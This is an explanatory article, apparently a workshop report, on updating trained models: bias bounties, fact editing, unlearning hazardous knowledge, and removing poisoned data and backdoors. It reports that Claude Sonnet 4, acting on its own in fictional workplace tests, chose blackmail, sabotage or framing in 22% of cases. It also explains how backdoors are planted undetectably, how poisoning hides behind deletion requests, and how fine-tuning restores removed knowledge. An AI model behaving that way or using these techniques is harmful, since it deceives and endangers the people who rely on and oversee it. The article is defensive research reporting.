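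But groups can overlap. Suppose a hospital accepts a patch for patients over 65 and later one for women. Women over 65 now get the newer model, which may be worse for them, so the error for all patients over 65 could rise again. After each patch, the algorithm therefore compares the current model with every earlier version on every group already patched. If an earlier version did sufficiently better on one of those groups, the algorithm adds a rule that sends the group back to that version. These repairs can make further repairs necessary, but each accepted change lowers total error by at least ε/2, where ε is a threshold set in advance, so there can be at most 2/ε changes.

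The formal protection for earlier groups is limited. A group's error can still exceed its lowest level under any earlier version by up to ε divided by the group's share of users. With ε = 0.03 and a group of 20%, error could rise by 15 percentage points, enough to undo the whole patch in the example. A smaller ε gives better protection but needs a much larger holdout set, since the size grows with 1/ε³. At ε = 0.03, the bound requires about 25 million labeled records to check 1,000 submissions with 95% confidence. Checking a million submissions would take only about 42 million, so the required size depends far more on ε than on the number of submissions.

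These are worst-case figures, and the method did better in practice. Globus-Harris and colleagues tried it on US census data with holdout sets of roughly 4,400 to 39,400 records, starting from a deliberately simple model and submitting patches for 11 demographic groups in turn. Once a group had a patch, its error never rose on the holdout data, but the algorithm had used the same data to decide which changes to accept, which makes the result less impressive. Groups still waiting for a patch had no such protection. When predicting income in Oregon, the error for Native residents rose significantly after the algorithm merged patches for young and middle-aged people. The order of submission also affected the error for individual groups. Two orders for the same New York employment task gave total errors within 0.04 points of each other, but the error for Black residents differed by 6.5 points.

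A bounty of this kind can correct a model only on the data the company has. If the company collected few records from a group, or failed to record the facts that matter for it, testing on the holdout set will not reveal the problem. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports concerns that companies may have little reason to act on what participants find, and that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest. Automatic merging helps with the first concern, provided the company agrees to it in advance.

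### Editing a single fact

Model editing was a subject at the main ICML conference that week, but no UpML talk had it in its title. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which Finn co-wrote, used the example of language models that still named Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson had taken office. An edit that corrects this should change some answers without affecting others.

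| Question | Effect of a good edit | Property tested |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Changes to Boris Johnson | Success |
| Who is the UK PM? | Changes to Boris Johnson | Generalization to a rephrasing |
| True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM | Changes to false | Generalization to a consequence |
| Who is the UK deputy PM? | No change | Locality, on a similar question |
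| What club does Messi play for? | No change | Locality, on an unrelated question |

Success means the edited model gives the new answer to the question used in the edit. Generalization means it also does so for rephrasings and related questions, and locality means its other answers stay the same. The hard cases are near the boundary of what an edit should change. They include questions that resemble the edited one but have a different answer, and questions that depend on the same fact even though they look unrelated.

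Many editors available in 2022 changed the model's weights. A developer trained a second network to turn an example such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" into a small change to them. Mitchell and colleagues found that such editors handled the hard cases badly and often failed after many edits. Each editor also worked only for the model it had been trained on.

SERAC leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as text in a memory. When a question arrives, a small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to it. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model answers. Otherwise, a separate "counterfactual" model answers, using the question and the most relevant edit. If the memory holds an edit saying that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, the counterfactual model would receive it with the question "Is Messi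 at Barça?" and should answer "no". No stored edit applies to "Why is the sky blue?", so the original model answers it.

Because the edits stay separate, they interfere with one another less, and a developer can use the same editor with different models. Mitchell and colleagues reported that SERAC was the only method to do well on all three of their harder tests: question answering, fact-checking and changing the sentiment a chatbot expresses on a topic. One drawback is that a smaller model answers every question within an edit's scope. Another is that the scope classifier can make a mistake and send a question to the wrong model. The old fact also remains in the original weights, which matters little for a change of prime minister but would matter if the edit were meant to keep someone from extracting that fact.

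### Repeated edits and realistic tests

A deployed model holds many facts that need repeated correction, such as the name of a prime minister. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that a series of edits is harder than one because small unintended changes add up, later edits can overwrite earlier ones, and the editor has to take in new facts quickly without disturbing the old ones. Testing a single edit on a fresh model doesn't reveal these problems.

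Recent results on long series of edits are mixed. *EtCon* (2025) compared its method, which consolidates edits with further training, with other editors under conditions meant to resemble real use. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged between 44.2 and 56.8 out of 100 on three sets of facts, while the best competing editor on each set scored between 12.5 and 21.1. Its locality, across two models, was only 24.2% to 33.6%. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines locality as unrelated answers staying exactly the same, and by that standard the method changes most of them. Over 3,000 edits, the success rate of a fine-tuning method in the same comparison fell from 16.6% to almost zero.

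Some newer methods deteriorate much earlier. The editor in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67.3% overall after 20 successive edits to a Llama model and 59.2% after 40. Others are designed for far more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested a method on up to two million edits and found that it beat its closest competitor at 500,000. In the standard tests, with about 20,000 edits, several earlier editors scored near zero on one model. The papers use different facts, models and scoring rules, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the methods. In each case, the researchers were also testing their own method.

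A high locality score can mislead, because an editor that changed nothing would score perfectly. *HiEdit* (2026), which applied 8,000 edits one at a time, found that some methods preserved unrelated answers well only because they largely failed to make the edits.

In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) raise the more basic objection that locality tests use hand-picked questions instead of those a model receives in service. They asked developers to declare, before training, which inputs an update was meant to affect, and then counted the decisions that changed on all other inputs. They tested fine-tuning and other kinds of update this way on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. When they trained small add-on sets of parameters for a single domain or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared scope. Editing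 could also look local on average while changing every answer in one category of question.

Accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside its scope, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong, yet accuracy there rose by only 1.1 points because the changes roughly cancelled out. A user who relied on an answer that became wrong would be worse off despite the higher average.

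Usama and Qadir found a partial remedy, which is to also train the update to reproduce the old model's decisions on a range of unlabeled questions. This reduced unintended changes three- to sevenfold for most such updates. A few hundred to a few thousand unlabeled samples were then enough to certify that no more than 5% of decisions outside the update's scope had changed. On one of their two main models, the remedy reduced a small medical improvement. It did not work for open-ended chat, where just grouping the inputs differently altered the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses.

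### Correcting conduct instead of facts

Developers usually want a correction to a model's bad behavior to carry over to other situations, whereas an edit to a fact fails if it changes too much. Teaching a model not to resort to blackmail in one situation is of little use if it sabotages someone's work in another.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model acting on its own in a fictional workplace would advance its goals by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did not take the unethical option lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on responses that also reasoned about ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly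 three times as much data.

Training on cases like those in the test mainly improved results on the test itself. It did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Such training can leave a developer less informed, because the test no longer detects a problem that is still present elsewhere. Anthropic had used these scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This comparison is suggestive at best, since the two models differ in many other ways.

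A different dataset worked better in the more controlled experiments on Sonnet 4. Its conversations show the assistant advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the assistant itself is never tempted. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations, the team matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the broader audit. The misbehavior rate depended heavily on the quality of the advice. It was 19% instead of about 1% when the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely.

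Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as correct choices, but they do not fully understand the mechanism. The audits are broader than the test but still cover a limited set of situations, and the experiments mainly used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

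## Removing hazardous knowledge and the effects of poisoned data

A developer removing a dangerous capability has no definite forget set, unlike one removing a patient's record. Poisoned data consists of separate corrupted examples that someone placed in the training set to change how the model behaves, but the developer may have found only some of them.

### Knowledge that no single document contains

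*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. A developer could delete every document that names such a molecule and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still derive the formula. Deleting all of school chemistry would make that much harder but would ruin the model for chemistry students. The image generator CommonCanvas shows the same effect in a harmless setting. Its developers left out unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but the training data still included people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like him.

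Retraining without the forget set is therefore the right standard for deleting a person's record, but it does not guarantee that a capability is gone. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) call privacy the most viable use of unlearning for this reason. They warn that a model could rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a security exploit. They base this warning on an argument about how capabilities arise, and report no experiment of their own to show how often it happens.

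Saying that a model has "unlearned" something dangerous can mean different things. The model may refuse to answer even though it still contains the information, as chatbots often do after safety training. It may score badly on a test because the developer has disrupted how it processes the topic. Or the knowledge may be so thoroughly removed that restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. These differences matter most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

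### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on hazardous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) along with a new unlearning method. The version published at ICML has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them would not help an attacker much. As a check, the team also tested two models on 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after treatment with an early version of the unlearning method.

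The final method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token of text. It continues training the model to minimize

L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where L_forget is the average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t of hazardous text, and L_retain is the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens of harmless text. Here h(t) is the activation at one chosen layer, h₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c is a scaling factor, and α sets the balance between the two aims.

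Suppose each token's activation had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 20. The target for every hazardous token would be (12, 16). A hazardous token with activation (1, 2) would add 11² + 14² = 317 to the forget loss, and training would push its activation toward the target. A harmless token with the same activation would add nothing to the retain loss as long as its activation didn't change. Li and colleagues found that such large activations in an early layer make it hard for later layers to process the text. RMU changes the weights of only three layers.

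They used biology papers and software documents as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
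|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

On Zephyr-7B, three older methods removed less hazardous knowledge than RMU and damaged the model more. RMU lowered the average MMLU score only slightly, but scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, so it also removed introductory knowledge that students and defenders need.

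Li and colleagues also tested whether the treated models retained knowledge that didn't appear in their answers. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search found a prompt that extracted an answer from the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. The researchers concluded that the method did more than superficially hide the information.

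### Relearning

Later tests contradicted that conclusion. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a study in which a very small amount of further training on unrelated material restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with RMU. The model couldn't have learned virology from unrelated material, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The study concluded that existing unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge and are about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training. Barez and colleagues cite another analysis, which attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that the treated model adds to its activations when it detects a hazardous topic.

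The benchmark scores are some evidence of disruption. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. The treated Zephyr model scored 31%, worse than a person who knew no biology but used this pattern. The evidence is weak, because a model that knew no biology would not necessarily notice the pattern.

A more careful test, by Deeb and Roger in 2024, divides the facts to be removed into two groups. After the model has unlearned both, the tester trains it on one group and asks about the other. If the facts are independent, the model can recover the second group only if it still held those facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% from this test and describes the reason for the weakness as still poorly understood. Facts from the model's original training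 came back, but Deeb and Roger did find what looked like real removal in one case, where the model had learned invented facts through fine-tuning.

### Filtering before training

Hazardous knowledge can't be revived in a model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. Their filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. One version removes all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of those in the main training stage. In another, a small classifier reviews some of the flagged documents and puts the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models trained on filtered data did no worse on general tests.

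The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The two did about equally well until the team trained the models further. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards.

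This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive tampering, but it comes from fairly weak models. Even the unfiltered model answered only about 50% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and none had been trained to act as a chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 300 million tokens is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

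Filtered models can still use hazardous information given to them, and they did well when the test supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood supplied passages combined with further training. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for conduct. Other teams that filtered out toxic text did not get reliably safer models, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive.

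Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' filter at 44%, so 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless. A filter that flagged fewer documents would keep more useful science but miss more hazardous text. Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. Documents labeled hazardous update only that part, and documents labeled harmless pass through the network with that part switched off. Unlabeled documents train the whole network, but those on the hazardous subject turn out to change mainly the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

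Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to restore the original performance. It took 13 million tokens with RMU and 92 million with their method. A strict filter that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched the 92 million, while a filter for biology alone reached 85 million. Their method's advantage over filtering is therefore that the model keeps more of its other knowledge, though it requires about 6% more computation. The model was tiny by current standards. In even smaller models, leakage into the rest of the network fell as size increased, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

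*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It also reports that most leading AI companies now use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. It is hard to judge how well they do this. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result.

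### Whether unlearning is a useful safeguard

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, which users can reach only through a company's servers. A user who gets past such a model's refusals learns little if the hazardous knowledge is missing or badly scrambled, and the company can give vetted virologists the original version. Relearning matters less here because outsiders can't change the weights unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service. For an open-weight model, a method that further training quickly reverses offers very little protection.

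Bogen and colleagues, who include Papernot, object to the aim as well as the methods. They argue that removing information from a model's parameters does not guarantee suppressing it in the outputs, or vice versa, and that neither controls what people do with an answer. A user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one harmless detail explained, and no method can remove every such detail. Bogen and colleagues advise policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

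Barez and colleagues add that removal can make a model less safe. A coding assistant that no longer understands security flaws may stop noticing them in the code it writes. Developers will also discover new forms of a dangerous capability over time, and each further round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded.

Most of these objections apply to filtering too. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could recall specialist facts, so it does not show whether a much stronger model could work them out from the biology left in the training data. But an incomplete safeguard can still be useful. Having to find expert data and run a long training job will stop some attackers whom a refusal would not.

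### Poisoned data

Poisoning seems like a better case for unlearning, because a developer who has identified every corrupted example knows exactly which data the model should forget. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), including UpML organizers Kamath and Sekhari, tested this case in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave eight practical unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. The models were an image classifier (ResNet-18, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10) and GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were favorable.

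Some of the attacks lowered accuracy on all inputs, and others caused errors only on chosen images or on reviews containing a trigger word. The last attack was a harmless tracer. The team added random noise to some training examples, recorded it, and later checked whether the model's sensitivity to changes in those examples still correlated with the noise. For a model that had never trained on the noisy examples, the correlation would average zero.

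None of the eight methods matched retraining across the attacks. Continuing to train on the clean data worked fairly well against the general loss of accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%, and ten more passes through the clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But the same method usually failed against the targeted attacks and the tracer. A method that continued training only the last few layers left accuracy at 63.8%, lower than before the repair, and two others reduced the classifier to random guessing.

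The tracer also revealed a weakness in a common test for unlearning, which uses a model's loss to infer whether it trained on a given example. Most of the methods passed this test, although the tracer showed that the deleted examples still influenced the models.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change. Experiments with simple linear models supported both ideas, but the team did not confirm them in full neural networks.

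*MUBox* (2025), a separate evaluation, also found that success depends heavily on the type of attack and its setting. One method balanced accuracy and removal well when the attacker had only mislabeled images. It therefore makes sense to test a repaired model for the particular fault as well as for overall accuracy, and to retrain if the fault is serious and retraining is affordable.

### When only some of the bad data is known

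Developers often find only some of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 paper by Goel and colleagues, named this problem and showed that retraining from scratch can fail to solve it. Suppose an attacker has altered 500 of 50,000 training images and the developer finds and removes 400. Retraining still uses the other 100, so the new model learns the fault again. Goel and colleagues found that knowing 80% of the altered data was not enough when the attacker had altered 1% of the training set. Exact unlearning also fails, because its result matches that of retraining.

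An approximate method can therefore beat the usual standard. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) weakens the parameters that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. If the undiscovered bad examples rely on the same parameters, this removes their effect too. Goel and colleagues found that SSD removed one well-known type of backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, when only 10% of the altered data was known. But SSD was among the methods that failed in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, even when all the poisoned data was identified, so its success depends on the attack.

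Later work improves on parts of this. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% with SSD to 1.41% with a version less sensitive to outliers. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) presents a method for developers who no longer have the training data. The method uses a small set of corrupted samples to estimate the direction in which the corruption moved the parameters, then subtracts it. For example, if learning the corruption raises a parameter by 0.06, the repair lowers it by some multiple of 0.06.

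*Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* instead tries to find the missing examples. It starts from an input that the model gets wrong because of the poison, traces which training examples influenced that answer, and retrains without them. The method worked against three attacks on image models. However, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods degrade rapidly once the developer has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

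### Hidden backdoors and hostile deletion requests

Zamir's invited talk at UpML concerned backdoors that a model's developer may be unable to find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that lets them change its output by slightly altering an input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish a backdoored classifier from a clean one. For certain simple types of model, even someone who sees all the parameters and the training data can't detect the backdoor.

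Many cruder backdoors can be detected, but the proof means that a model from an untrusted supplier can pass inspection and still contain a backdoor. Unlearning may not help either, because the person who trained the model can plant the backdoor through the random choices made in training, leaving no bad examples to delete. It is safer to retrain the model oneself on trusted data, but updatable machine learning is meant to avoid that expense.

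Deletion requests can also cause harm. After the workshop, all three UpML organizers worked with Di and Douglas on *Hidden Poison*, which shows that an attacker can contribute harmful examples along with others that mask their effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks for the masking examples to be deleted. Exact unlearning gives no protection, because retraining on the remaining data would produce the same harmful model. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes another attack, in which deleting the attacker's data makes the errors of approximate unlearning too large, forcing the developer to keep retraining. A company that must honor deletion requests can test the model after each batch of deletions, as it would after any other update, and keep enough computing power in reserve to retrain.
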